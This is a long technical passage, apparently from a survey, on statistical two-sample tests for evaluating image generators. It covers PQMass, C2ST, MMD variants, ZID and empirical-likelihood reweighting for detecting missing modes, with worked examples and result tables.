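where z̄_r and z̄_g are the averages for m real and n generated images and S is the pooled covariance matrix of the vectors. Multiplying by S⁻¹ puts the J differences on a common scale and allows for correlations between them. With large samples and equal distributions, T² follows a chi-square distribution with J degrees of freedom, so the test doesn't need permutations.

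With 0 as the only witness point and 100 draws each from the normal distribution and the coin, the difference in average similarity is 0.101, the variance of the similarity is 0.077 for the normal distribution and 0 for the coin, and T² is about 13. The 5% threshold with one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the test would usually reject. At t = 0.885, however, the two mean embeddings are equal, so a test with only that witness point would have no power beyond its false-alarm rate. In 2016 Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed choosing the points to maximize power, using images held out from the test.

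The kernel makes Hotelling's T² sensitive to more than the mean. Each witness point adds the condition that average similarity to that image is the same in both samples, and the kernel versions of the empirical-likelihood tests use the same conditions. Bayer and Spergel applied T² without a kernel to simulated measurements of the cosmic microwave background. When they varied the noise level between observations but kept its average power the same, the test rejected at about its false-alarm rate, however strong the contamination.

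### Counting images in regions

If two distributions are equal, every region of feature space holds the same share of each. Lemos, Sharief and colleagues (2024), in *PQMass*, turn this into a test by counting. They pick reference points at random, half from each sample, and remove them from the data. They assign every remaining image to its nearest reference point, which divides the space into non-overlapping regions called Voronoi cells. For region j, let r_j and g_j be the numbers of real and generated images. With equal sample sizes, the statistic is

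χ² = Σ (r_j − g_j)² / (r_j + g_j)

When the sample sizes differ, the same Pearson statistic compares each count with the count expected from the pooled proportions. If the distributions are equal and the samples are large, χ² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of regions.

Suppose the three reference points for the coin and the normal distribution are −1, 0 and 1, so the region boundaries are −0.5 and 0.5. We'd expect about 31, 38 and 31 of 100 normal draws to fall in the three regions, and about 50, 0 and 50 of 100 coin flips. The outer regions add about 4.5 each to the chi-squared statistic and the middle one adds 38. The total is about 47, well above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom.

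With only −1 and 1 as reference points, the boundary would be 0, both distributions would put half their probability on each side, and the test would miss the difference. Lemos and colleagues prove that if two distributions with smooth densities differ, a random partition into two regions has a positive chance of distinguishing them, and this chance approaches 1 as the number of regions grows. They recommend repeating the test with new reference points. The average of several such statistics no longer has a chi-square distribution, so Bayer and Spergel, who average ten partitions, use permutations and redraw the regions after every shuffle. Their procedure took 2.8 seconds in the experiment where MMD took 0.013 seconds.

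The method needs only distances between images, and Lemos and colleagues mostly apply it to raw pixels. They compared ImageNet training images with test images using 100 regions, where the expected value of χ² is 99. On clean images, χ² averaged 95.6. As they added noise to the training images, χ² passed the 5% threshold of 123 at a noise variance of 0.03 and reached 352 at 0.10. A rival score that uses features from the network DINOv2 barely changed between clean images and a variance of 0.03. Pixel distances suit this comparison because the noise changes every pixel. But they can also be large between images that look alike, as the two-pixel shifts showed.

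A very small χ² can also be a warning, because a generator that copies its training images produces counts closer to the training set's than an independent sample would. Lemos and colleagues propose a second p-value for this case. Their ordinary p-value is the probability of counts at least this uneven if the two distributions assign equal mass to the regions, but they misdescribe it as an estimate of the probability that the masses are equal. According to *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026), PQMass can't evaluate a conditional distribution, such as that of the images for each requested label.

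### Training a classifier

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier two-sample test (C2ST) compares real and generated images without a kernel or regions. It labels the real images 0 and the generated images 1, trains a classifier on half of the pooled data, and measures the classifier's accuracy on the other half. If the two distributions are equal, no classifier can do better than guessing, so the expected accuracy is 50%. The test rejects equality when the accuracy is too far above 50%.

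With 200 images in each sample, training the classifier on half of the 400 leaves 200 for measuring its accuracy. If the classifier is only guessing, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the test rejects at level 0.05 when accuracy reaches about 56%. Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was about each image. Cheng and Cloninger's variant instead averages the classifier's raw output.

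This method's advantage is that the classifier can learn which features matter. But it needs enough images to learn from, and a weak classifier makes the test weak, since 50% accuracy may mean only that training failed. To calibrate the test with little compute, Chen keeps the trained classifier fixed and shuffles only the labels of the held-out images. Bayer and Spergel retrained theirs for every shuffle, which let them use all the data through cross-validation but took 96 seconds per test.

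### Learning on one half and testing on the other

A researcher could also learn the kernel. In the deep-kernel test that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, a neural network transforms the images before the kernel compares them, and training adjusts the network to maximize an estimate of the test's power. Training and testing on the same images would cause false alarms, because a flexible network can find a difference between any two finite samples. Retraining the network after every shuffle would prevent this but require a lot of computation. It takes less computation to split the data, train the network on one half, and run an ordinary permutation test on the other half with the network held fixed.

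The flow-based test of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, called ZF2ST, splits the data in the same way but learns something different. It pairs a real image X with a generated image Y and blends them:

Z_t = (1 − t)X + tY

Suppose we draw X and Y independently from the two distributions, see only their average z = (X + Y)/2, and have to guess the difference Y − X. If the distributions are equal, X and Y are interchangeable, so the best guess is 0 for every z. If they differ, the best guess can be nonzero for some z. For example, if X is standard normal and Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the best guess is 2 tanh(2z) − 2z, which is about 0.52 at z = 0.5.

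A best guess of 0 for Y − X at every halfway blend proves equality only if the distributions meet an extra condition, so Wang and colleagues use all values of t up to 1/2. For each pair, they toss a coin to show the blend at either t or 1 − t. The best guess is then g(z, t), the average of Y − X among pairs with the blend z. The average of ‖g‖² is zero only when the distributions are equal.

They don't estimate that average directly, because squaring an imperfect estimate of g gives a positive number even when g is 0. They train a network h on the first half of the data and compute a score for each pair in the second half:

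s = h(z, t) · (Y − X)

If the distributions are equal, s averages zero whatever the network has learned, because swapping X and Y and reversing the coin toss leaves the blend unchanged but flips the sign of s. The test statistic is the average score divided by its standard error. To calibrate the test, we randomly flip the signs of the scores, recompute the average and apply the plus-one formula. Each round of flips reuses the same scores, so it takes almost no computation.

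The network can learn by predicting Y − X, which is ordinary training for a flow-based generator, or by maximizing the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation. This ratio, SNR, determines the power. At level 0.05, with n held-out pairs, power is approximately

1 − Φ(1.645 − √n × SNR)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an SNR of 0.1, the power is about 72% for 500 pairs and 94% for 1,000. Splitting 1,000 pairs in half therefore has a real cost, which the test recovers only if the network learns a good enough h from the half it trains on. On three of four CIFAR-10 generators, the version that maximizes SNR had more power than all the rival tests.

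*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also trains networks on part of the data. The test adds noise to each sample until both become the same Gaussian, and compares how well the networks remove the noise from each. Its statistic is a difference between averages of per-image scores, so users can see which images contributed most to a rejection.

### Combining kernels without splitting

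Splitting is unnecessary if the set of kernels is fixed in advance and the calibration accounts for trying all of them. Bayer and Spergel use five Gaussian kernels with bandwidths from a quarter of the median distance to four times it. For each bandwidth, they compute MMD² under the actual labelling and every shuffled one, then standardize these values by their mean and standard deviation. The test statistic for a labelling is its largest standardized value over the five bandwidths. The test still has the correct level because this maximum is computed the same way for the actual and shuffled labellings.

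Two widely used tests apply the same idea to many more kernels. MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, runs a test for each kernel and adjusts all the thresholds together to keep the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, combines the kernels' statistics into one. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) takes a similar approach without any training. It blends every real image with every generated one, adds noise, and compares the distribution of blends close to the real images with that of blends close to the generated ones. To combine several noise levels, it ranks each labelling's statistic among those of all the shuffled labellings at each level, then combines the ranks.

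Tests with fixed kernels keep all the data for testing, but they can detect only the differences those kernels pick up at the available sample size. In Bayer and Spergel's simulations of six instrument faults, with 100 measurements of nine numbers each, the two MMD methods and PQMass generally had similar detection rates. The classifier needed stronger contamination to detect several of the faults.

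### ZID's two coordinates

MMD and the other statistics so far are large for many kinds of difference and don't reveal which kind is present. Chen's test, ZID (*Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic*), starts from the same pairwise similarities but keeps two numbers instead of one. Let U_x be the total similarity over all pairs of real images, and U_y the total over all pairs of generated images. With m real and n generated images, define

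W = U_x / (m − 1) + U_y / (n − 1)

D = U_x − U_y

Subtracting the mean of each of these over all relabellings and dividing by its standard deviation gives Z_W and Z_D. Z_W is large when images in both samples resemble their own sample more than expected by chance, as happens when one distribution shifts away from the other. Z_D is large when one sample is more tightly clustered than the other.

MMD contains the same information as W and leaves out D. The total similarity in the pooled data doesn't depend on the labels, so more similarity within the groups means less between them. The unbiased estimate of MMD² is therefore a constant times the difference between W and its permutation mean.

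MMD² can be small even when a generator loses variety. Suppose real images have 128 independent features with variance 1, and the generator produces the same distribution with every deviation from the mean shrunk by 10%. The average squared distance is 256 between two real images, 207.4 between two generated ones, and 231.7, halfway, between a real and a generated one. In high dimensions, most distances are close to these averages. A Gaussian kernel with σ² = 231.7 turns them into similarities of about 0.576, 0.639 and 0.607, in the same order. The real-real similarity is below the real-generated one by about as much as the generated-generated similarity is above it, so the two differences nearly cancel in MMD², which is about 0.0017. The difference between the two within-group similarities is 0.064, about 38 times as large.

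ZID computes Z_W and Z_D for three measures of similarity, which gives six numbers, or arms:

- **GPK-med** is a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance.
- **GPK-small** is a Gaussian kernel with 0.175 times that bandwidth, which makes it sensitive to unusually close pairs.
- **RISE** links each image to its nearest neighbours and gives a link more weight the closer the neighbour ranks.

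To combine the arms, Chen converts each one to the two-sided tail probability it would have under a normal distribution and sorts these from smallest, r₍₁₎, to largest, r₍₆₎. The score is

S = −log( min over i of 6 r₍ᵢ₎ / i )

with the quantity inside the logarithm capped at 1. If one arm is 2.5 and the rest are 0, the score is 2.6. If all six are 2.5, it is 4.4. A strong signal in one arm therefore counts, agreement between arms counts for more, and arms with opposite signs can't cancel. The arms depend on one another, so Chen doesn't treat the result as a probability. He shuffles the labels and recomputes the whole score each time to get the p-value.

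The signed readout uses only the three Z_D arms. It takes a value only when the combined size of those arms is significant in the permutation test and all the individually large arms have the same sign. A negative readout means under-dispersion, where the generated images are more alike than the real ones, and a positive readout means over-dispersion. If the large arms have different signs, Chen reports the conflict without choosing a direction.

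### Eight controlled departures

Chen tested ZID on Inception features of real CIFAR-10 images, reduced to 128 dimensions. Each run drew two separate sets of 200 images and altered the second in one of eight ways. Four of the alterations restored the original mean and covariance, so FID cannot detect them. He repeated each comparison 300 times at level 0.05 and used permutations to turn FID, KID, C2ST and nine other scores into tests.

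The last three columns of the table extend the earlier comparison of mild and severe collapse to all eight departures. They give the number of pairs, out of 100, in which the severe sample scored at least as high as the mild one.

| Departure | ZID power | Highest power among the 12 rivals | FID: pairs in order | KID: pairs in order | ZID: pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in location | 0.83 | 0.89 (KID) | 98 | 100 | 99 |
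| Change in spread | 0.75 | 0.87 (PERMDISP) | 27 | 64 | 100 |
| Linear dependence between features | 0.73 | 0.87 (FID) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nonlinear dependence | 0.98 | below ZID | 45 | 61 | 92 |
| Skewness | 0.85 | below ZID | 50 | 61 | 100 |
| Kurtosis (heaviness of tails) | 0.85 | below ZID | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Two clusters with matched moments | 0.72 | below ZID | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| Noise in directions where real images barely vary | 0.83 | 0.93 (Density) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

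The PERMDISP test compares the average distance of each sample's points from that sample's centre. The ZID powers come from a second run at the same strengths. In the original run, ZID had powers of 0.97, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.71 on the four departures where it was the most powerful test.

ZID was never below 0.70, while each of the twelve rivals had a power of 0.08 or less on at least one departure. A specialist often beat it on the specialist's own kind of difference. Chen didn't include C2ST in the ordering experiment, but a separate comparison with the same number of images and dimensions gives its power on four simpler changes:

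| Change to the second sample | ZID | FID | KID | C2ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every deviation from the mean shrunk by 5% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Added noise, a quarter of each feature's standard deviation | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Shift of 0.4 standard deviations along the main direction | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Two of the ten classes missing | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.15 |

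C2ST's power was only slightly above its false-alarm rate, and below it in one row. Its small network was trained on only 100 images from each sample, so these figures are weak evidence about classifiers trained on more data.

As the theory predicts, the Z_W arms mainly detected the location shift and the Z_D arms the change in spread. With only the Z_W arms, ZID had a power of 0.85 on the location shift and 0.07 on the change in spread. With only the Z_D arms, its power was 0.06 and 0.84, respectively. Removing RISE lowered the average power over the eight departures from 0.82 to 0.49. Removing GPK-small left the average unchanged but lowered the power on nonlinear dependence from 0.98 to 0.86.

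Chen used pilot runs to set the strength of each departure so that the best method's power would be high but below 1. The powers therefore can't show whether one kind of departure is harder to detect than another, and the gap between ZID and its rivals would be narrower at strengths where every method detects the change or none does. Chen also co-wrote the papers that introduced RISE and GPK, so the component tests are partly his own, and he chose the eight departures. An independent comparison, with departures chosen by someone else, would be stronger evidence. RISE alone ordered the pairs about as well as the full ZID, with an average accuracy of 96.9% against 96.8%.

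### A guidance sweep

The controlled departures change one property at a time, but a real generator can differ from the data in several ways at once. Chen therefore tested ZID on the ImageNet diffusion model DiT-XL/2, with guidance strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each of six classes at each strength, he compared 500 generated images with 500 real images of the same class, using all 2,048 Inception features. The test rejected equality with p = 0.002 in all 24 comparisons.

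Averaged over the classes, the ZID score is lowest at strength 2, as are FID and KID, but the signed readout also distinguishes scattered images from images with too little variety. It was positive (scattered) for all six classes at strength 1 and negative (too little variety) for all six at strengths 2, 4 and 8. For one class, the values at the four strengths were 41, −50, −100 and −148. The generated images were therefore too alike even at strength 2, where FID was best, though in one class only slightly (−5.9).

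The averages hide some disagreement between the scores. FID was better at strength 2 than at strength 1 in every class, but KID and the ZID score were both better at strength 1 in two of the six classes.

Recall fell in every class as guidance rose, which supports this interpretation of the readout. Chen found nearly the same pattern in SiT-XL/2, a related model, where the readout was positive at guidance strength 1 and negative at 4, 8 and 16 for all six classes. At strength 2 it was negative for five classes and had no direction for the sixth. For a StyleGAN2-ADA model of faces, the readout fell from −23 to −1,216 as truncation tightened from 0.9 to 0.5.

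ZID doesn't always give a clear direction. For a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, it showed under-dispersion at 5 denoising steps, but its arms had conflicting signs at 15 and 25 steps. This can happen when a sample is too tight at one scale and too loose at another. Even a clear result describes the sample as a whole, so finding that a model's butterflies are under-dispersed doesn't show which kinds of butterfly are missing.

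## Empirical likelihood: reweighting real images until they match the model

Empirical likelihood starts with equal weights on the real images and changes them as little as possible until their weighted average matches the average of the model's images. If the model makes too few dogs, the real images of dogs get less weight, so the weights help a researcher find the kinds of images a model leaves out. The test statistic is the total amount of reweighting.

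### The likelihood of a reweighted sample

Owen (1988), in *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Intervals for a Single Functional*, built a likelihood that doesn't require a formula for the distribution of the data. Take n real images, x₁ to xₙ, and consider only distributions that put all their probability on these images, with probability πᵢ on image i. The probability of drawing exactly this sample is then the product of the weights. It is largest when every weight is 1/n, so the likelihood ratio

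R = (nπ₁)(nπ₂) … (nπₙ)

is 1 for equal weights and smaller for any others.

Let f(x) be the features of an image and c the average of the model's features. The empirical likelihood problem is to find the weights that

maximize Σ log πᵢ, subject to πᵢ ≥ 0, Σ πᵢ = 1 and Σ πᵢ f(xᵢ) = c.

If the real distribution has mean c, the average of the real sample will be close to c, and small changes to the weights will make the weighted average equal c. If even the best weights give a ratio far below 1, the real mean is probably not c.

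Owen explains why the distributions must stay on the observed images, or at least within some bounded region. Otherwise, moving a tiny probability ε to a very distant point could produce any mean while keeping R above (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is nearly 1. He credits Thomas and Grunkemeier with first using such ratios, for survival probabilities in 1975.

*Empirical Likelihood and General Estimating Equations* (Qin and Lawless, 1994) extended the method from means to any quantity that can be defined by a moment condition, which requires the average of some function m(x) to be 0. For the mean, m(x) = f(x) − c. Adding the products of every pair of features to f(x) would match everything FID compares, but no reweighting of 10,000 images can normally satisfy the millions of resulting conditions. In their simplest test, Ravuri and colleagues match only the 2,048 feature averages.

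### The dual problem

Nobody needs to search over 10,000 weights directly. Setting the derivatives of the constrained problem to zero gives

πᵢ = 1 / ( n (1 + λᵀm(xᵢ)) )

where λ is a vector with one number (a Lagrange multiplier) per moment condition. The best λ is the one that maximizes

Σ log(1 + λᵀm(xᵢ))

and this maximum equals −log R. Statisticians call this the dual of the original problem. It has 2,048 unknowns instead of 10,000, no constraint to enforce separately, and a single peak, so Newton's method can find the solution quickly. Owen introduced this reduction for vectors in 1990. The logarithm is undefined for negative numbers, but no weight can exceed 1, so 1 + λᵀm(xᵢ) is at least 1/n at the solution. Below that value Owen replaces the logarithm with a quadratic, which keeps the search from failing along the way and leaves the answer unchanged.

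The vector λ is a direction in feature space, and an image loses weight if its features lie far along it. Multiplying all the features by an invertible matrix changes λ but not the weights, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a scale for the features. Rescaling them would change FID, and using a Gaussian kernel also requires choosing a bandwidth.

### Ten cats and dogs

Suppose the reference sample has ten images, five cats and five dogs, and we know that the model produces 80% cats. The only feature is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, so c = 0.8.

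The five cats must have a total weight of 0.8 and the five dogs a total of 0.2. The product of the weights is largest when images of the same class have equal weights, so each cat gets 0.16 and each dog 0.04, compared with 0.10 before. The formula gives the same answer with λ = −1.875. For a cat, 1 + λ(1 − 0.8) = 0.625, and 1/(10 × 0.625) = 0.16. For a dog, 1 + λ(0 − 0.8) = 2.5, and 1/(10 × 2.5) = 0.04.

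The likelihood ratio is R = 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.107, and the test statistic −2 log R is 4.46.

To turn this into a p-value, Owen proved that if the real mean is c, −2 log R approaches a chi-square distribution as the sample grows. For a single feature it has one degree of freedom, and for a vector it has as many as the rank of the features' covariance matrix. No formula for the data's distribution enters the result. The reason is that when the sample is large and the real mean is c, λ is small, and replacing the logarithm by its first two terms gives

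−2 log R ≈ n (f̄ − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄ − c)

where f̄ is the average of the real features and S their covariance matrix. This is the squared distance between the two averages in units of sampling error, which follows a chi-square distribution by the central limit theorem.

With one degree of freedom, a statistic of 4.46 gives p ≈ 0.035, so the test rejects at level 0.05. But ten images are too few for the approximation, and here we can calculate the exact probability. If 80% of real images were cats, a sample of ten would have five cats or fewer 3.3% of the time, giving a statistic of 4.46 or more. It would have no dogs 10.7% of the time, and the statistic would then be infinite because no reweighting could bring the share of cats down to 80%. The true p-value is therefore about 0.14.

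In his lecture notes *Empirical Likelihood*, Owen (2014) warns that the plain chi-square threshold is too low in small samples, so the test rejects too often. He finds that a bootstrap works best. The researcher draws many new samples from the original one with replacement, tests each against the original sample's average, and takes the threshold from the resulting statistics. The bootstrap doesn't help in the ten-image example. Half of these images are dogs, so almost every new sample includes dogs, and the bootstrap p-value is 0.021, even further from 0.14.

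The chi-square limit also assumes that c is known exactly, but in practice c is an average over M generated images and has its own sampling error. When the distributions are equal, this error makes the statistic larger on average by a factor of about 1 + n/M. With 10,000 real and 50,000 generated images, the increase is about 20%, enough to cause many false rejections when there are 2,048 conditions.

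### Other measures of reweighting

Empirical likelihood is one way to measure how far the weights have moved from 1/n. Cressie and Read's family of divergences, which dates from 1984, contains many others:

CR(a) = 2 / (a(a + 1)) × Σ [ (nπᵢ)⁻ᵃ − 1 ]

As a approaches 0, this becomes −2 Σ log(nπᵢ), the empirical likelihood statistic. As a approaches −1, it becomes 2 Σ nπᵢ log(nπᵢ), the exponential tilting statistic. At a = −2, it is Σ (nπᵢ − 1)², the Euclidean likelihood statistic. According to Owen's notes, every member of the family has the same chi-square limit.

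*Higher Order Properties of GMM and Generalized Empirical Likelihood Estimators* (Newey and Smith, 2004) showed that all these methods share a dual of the same form, which is why researchers call them generalized empirical likelihood (GEL). Each method's weights are proportional to a simple function of λᵀm(x), whose shape determines which weights are possible. In the table, P̂ is the real sample with equal weights and P_π is the reweighted sample. The last two columns are for the ten cats and dogs.

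| Method | Divergence | Weight proportional to | Zero weights? | Negative weights? | Statistic | p (chi-square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | KL(P̂ ‖ P_π) | 1 / (1 + λᵀm) | No | No | 4.46 | 0.035 |
| Exponential tilting | KL(P_π ‖ P̂) | exp(λᵀm) | Yes | No | 3.85 | 0.050 |
| Euclidean likelihood | Squared differences | 1 + λᵀm | Yes | Yes | 3.60 | 0.058 |

All three methods give each cat image a weight of 0.16 and each dog image 0.04, because those are the only weights that make cats 80% of the total while weighting images of the same class equally. The three p-values still fall on both sides of 0.05 because each divergence measures the same change in weights differently. With large samples and small differences, the p-values would agree.

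The Euclidean likelihood statistic is n(f̄ − c)ᵀS⁻¹(f̄ − c), which is Hotelling's T² up to a constant. In the example it is 10 × 0.3² / 0.25 = 3.6. Any T² test, including the one that compares average similarities at witness points, therefore also gives a weight for each image. Some of these weights can be negative. If the ten real images had the same features as before but the model's average were 1.2, each cat would get 0.24 and each dog −0.04. The weighted average of the features would be 1.2, but −0.04 can't be a probability. Owen points out that even a variance calculated with such weights can be negative.

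### A model that never makes dogs

If the model makes only cats, c = 1, and the only nonnegative weights that work are 0.2 for each cat and 0 for each dog. The product of the weights is then 0, log R is −∞, and the empirical likelihood statistic is infinite. Exponential tilting gives a finite answer. Its divergence is

KL(P_π ‖ P̂) = 5 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.1) = 1 bit

because a dog with weight 0 contributes nothing to the sum.

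Ravuri and colleagues report a score of 2 raised to the divergence in bits, which is 2 here. If a model reproduces a share s of the real images perfectly and never produces the rest, its tilting score is 1/s. A model that made only two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, in equal numbers, would therefore score 5. The model with 80% cats scores 1.21 with exponential tilting and 1.25 with empirical likelihood.

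Empirical likelihood penalizes a nearly missing mode much more heavily than exponential tilting does. If 1% of the model's images were dogs, the divergence would be 2.33 bits with empirical likelihood and 0.92 with tilting. If none were, it would be infinite with empirical likelihood and 1 bit with tilting. An infinite divergence shows that something is missing, but it comes with no weights to identify what. Ravuri and colleagues therefore use exponential tilting when they look for dropped modes.

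Schennach (2007), in *Point Estimation with Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood*, gives another reason for caution with empirical likelihood. When no distribution satisfies all the moment conditions exactly, empirical likelihood estimates of the parameters can converge more slowly than usual. This result bears only indirectly on the tests here, which estimate no parameters.

### A lower bound on the distance from model to data

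The tilting score has an interpretation that doesn't depend on reweighting. Its dual problem is to find the λ that maximizes

λᵀc − log( (1/n) Σ exp(λᵀf(xᵢ)) )

and the maximum is the smallest possible KL(P_π ‖ P̂). In the cat example, this is 0.8λ − log(0.5e^λ + 0.5). The maximum is at λ = log 4 and equals 0.193 natural-log units, or 0.278 bits. The weights are proportional to exp(λ) = 4 for a cat and exp(0) = 1 for a dog, which again gives 0.16 and 0.04.

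The expression closely resembles the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any two distributions Q and P,

KL(Q ‖ P) = the largest value, over all functions h, of E_Q[h] − log E_P[exp(h)].

*Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (2020) states the formula as a maximum over all bounded functions. Suppose Q is the model, P is the real images, and only functions linear in the features, h(x) = λᵀf(x), are allowed. The first term is then λᵀc, where c is the model's average of f, and the formula becomes the tilting dual. A maximum over fewer functions can't be larger, so with unlimited data the tilting divergence is a lower bound on KL(q ‖ p), the divergence from the model to the real distribution.

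We can also identify the difference between the bound and the true value. For a single feature, *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) splits the divergence into two parts, and the same algebra works for several features:

KL(q ‖ p) = λᵀc − log E_p[exp(λᵀf)] + KL(q ‖ p_λ)

Here p_λ is the real distribution after tilting, which multiplies each image's probability by exp(λᵀf(x)) and rescales the total to 1. The last term is never negative. At the best λ, it measures how much the model still differs from the reweighted real images once their averages of f match.

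That remainder can be infinite. The coin and the normal distribution have the same mean and variance, so the bound is 0 even if the features are the value and its square. The true KL(q ‖ p) is infinite, because the normal distribution gives the coin's two values probability zero.

The bound applies to the distributions but not to every pair of samples. With finite data, the maximization also fits chance differences between the two averages, so even real training images scored above the ideal 1.0.

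### The convex hull condition

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. For a single feature, it is the interval from the smallest value to the largest. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle they form. A nonnegative reweighting of the real images can match the model's average, c, only if c lies in the convex hull of the real images' features.

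Ravuri and colleagues explain where c can lie for each method. Empirical likelihood needs c to be strictly inside the hull, since every weight must be positive. Exponential tilting also works when c is on the boundary. The Euclidean likelihood has a finite value wherever c is. For the cats and dogs, the hull is the interval from 0 to 1, so a c of 0.8 is inside it, 1 is on the boundary and 1.2 is outside.

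The boundary is a special case for tilting too. The condition for a solution with a finite λ is that the target lies in the relative interior of the set of achievable averages, meaning inside the set and off its edges (*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes*, 2026). In the example, λ is log 4 (1.39) when the model makes 80% cats and log 99 (4.60) when it makes 99%. It grows without limit as the share approaches 100%.

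Exponential tilting gives an image a weight of exactly zero only when c is on the boundary of the hull, because exp(λᵀm) is positive for any finite λ. When c is inside the hull, a weight can be as small as 10⁻³⁰ but not zero, so a reported zero may be a very small number that the software rounded. The distinction between "missing" and "very rare" therefore depends partly on numerical precision.

Ravuri and colleagues check the condition with the triangle algorithm, which either establishes that c is outside the hull or finds a point of the hull within a chosen distance of c. The algorithm can't distinguish a c just inside the hull from one on the boundary, so for empirical likelihood they also stop the search and report an infinite score if λ or the gradient grows beyond 10⁸.

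Because c is an average, a single generated image with extreme features can pull it outside the hull, even if all the others are good. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows.

### When a missing mode loses all its weight

We want real images from a missing mode to get weights near zero. Ravuri and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this. Suppose the real distribution is a mixture of the model's distribution and a second distribution that the model never samples from. Call the features of real images from the second distribution missing features, and the features of all other images, real or generated, covered features.

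The span of the covered features is the set of vectors made by adding and subtracting multiples of them. By the lemma, if the convex hull of the missing features shares no point with this span, every missing image gets weight zero.

The proof is short. Suppose that the missing images had a positive total weight a. The moment condition requires

c = (weighted sum of missing features) + (weighted sum of covered real features).

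If a were not 0, we could subtract the last sum from both sides and divide by a. The right side would then be a weighted average of missing features, so it would lie in their convex hull. The left side would be a combination of covered real features and c, which is an average of generated features, so it would lie in the span. The convex hull and the span would share a point, which contradicts the assumption, so a must be 0.

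The argument holds for any divergence that stays finite when some weights are zero, as exponential tilting's does, because the moment condition alone rules out positive weights on the missing images.

In a two-feature version of the cats and dogs example, each cat is (1, 0) and each dog is (0, 1). If the model makes only cats, the covered features span the horizontal axis. The dogs' point (0, 1) isn't on that axis, so the lemma applies and the dogs get zero weight. With the single feature from before, cats are 1 and their span is the whole line, which includes the dogs' value of 0. The lemma doesn't apply there, although the dogs' weights are still zero, so its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

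Ravuri and colleagues argue that the condition approximately holds for deep features such as Inception's Pool3, BYOL and a layer of the image classifier VGG16. Zero belongs to every span, but because these features are never negative, it can't be in the convex hull of the missing features unless some missing image has features that are all zero. A linear rule can also separate most classes, so combining the features of covered images is unlikely to reproduce those of a missing class.

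The lemma's condition usually fails in experiments like these, because a few thousand images are normally enough for their features to span all 2,048 dimensions, and that span intersects every convex hull. The lemma is therefore more useful for explaining the method than for predicting weights of exactly zero. It is more realistic to reason from the weights, which are proportional to exp(λᵀf(x)). If some linear function of the features is consistently lower for the missing class than for the others, then a λ in that direction shrinks the missing class's weights exponentially. So a missing class should get very small weights if it is easy to separate from the covered classes, and larger ones if it resembles them.

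### Removing classes from CIFAR-10

Ravuri and colleagues tested the mean version of exponential tilting on simulated generators, made by deleting zero, two, four, six or eight classes from CIFAR-10's training images. The reference sample was the CIFAR-10 test set, with 1,000 images per class. The moment condition required the reweighted test images to have the same average features as the generator's output.

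If a generator lacks two of ten classes, the correct weights total 1/8 for each of the other eight and 0 for the missing two. Ravuri and colleagues measured the error with the Hellinger distance, which for two sets of probabilities a and b is √(1 − Σ √(aⱼbⱼ)). The distance is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Ravuri and colleagues also converted coverage and the improved recall of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues into class weights. For coverage they used four nearest neighbours, which gave the recommended value of about 0.95 when no class was missing.

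Lower is better in this table of their results. "Equal weights" is the distance when every test image keeps a weight of 1/n, which they call chance.

| Features | Method | 0 missing | 2 missing | 4 missing | 6 missing | 8 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Equal weights | 0.000 | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.606 | 0.744 |
| Pool3 | Improved recall | 0.017 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.571 | 0.640 |
| Pool3 | Coverage | 0.002 | 0.158 | 0.315 | 0.414 | 0.481 |
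| Pool3 | GEL mean test | 0.009 | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.306 | 0.367 |
| BYOL | Improved recall | 0.015 | 0.207 | 0.363 | 0.499 | 0.509 |
| BYOL | Coverage | 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.371 | 0.475 | 0.559 |
| BYOL | GEL mean test | 0.006 | 0.147 | 0.246 | 0.312 | 0.379 |

The GEL weights were the most accurate whenever any class was missing. With Pool3 features, their advantage over coverage grew from about 10% with two missing classes to 24% with eight. When no class was missing, coverage was slightly more accurate.

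Changing the network hardly affected the GEL results, but coverage did much better than recall on Pool3 and worse on BYOL. Neither network had been trained on CIFAR-10. The GEL test also has no setting like the number of neighbours that coverage and recall require. Its stability and lack of such a setting are useful when a researcher doesn't know in advance which features or settings suit the data.

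The missing classes still received some weight. If the Hellinger distance is H, they hold at most 1 − (1 − H²)² of the total weight. For the GEL test on Pool3, that is at most 4% with two missing classes and 25% with eight, compared with 20% and 80% under equal weights. A user who looked at the class totals could easily see a problem with the missing classes, but individual images from them could still keep noticeable weight.

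Ravuri and colleagues report that empirical likelihood was also very sensitive to the missing classes, but once a few classes were missing, c reached the boundary of the convex hull, where the method fails.

The test doesn't need labels for the generated images. The researcher uses the labels of the real images only afterwards, to add up the weights by class. If the real images have no labels, the researcher could look at the ones with the lowest weights and judge by eye what they have in common.

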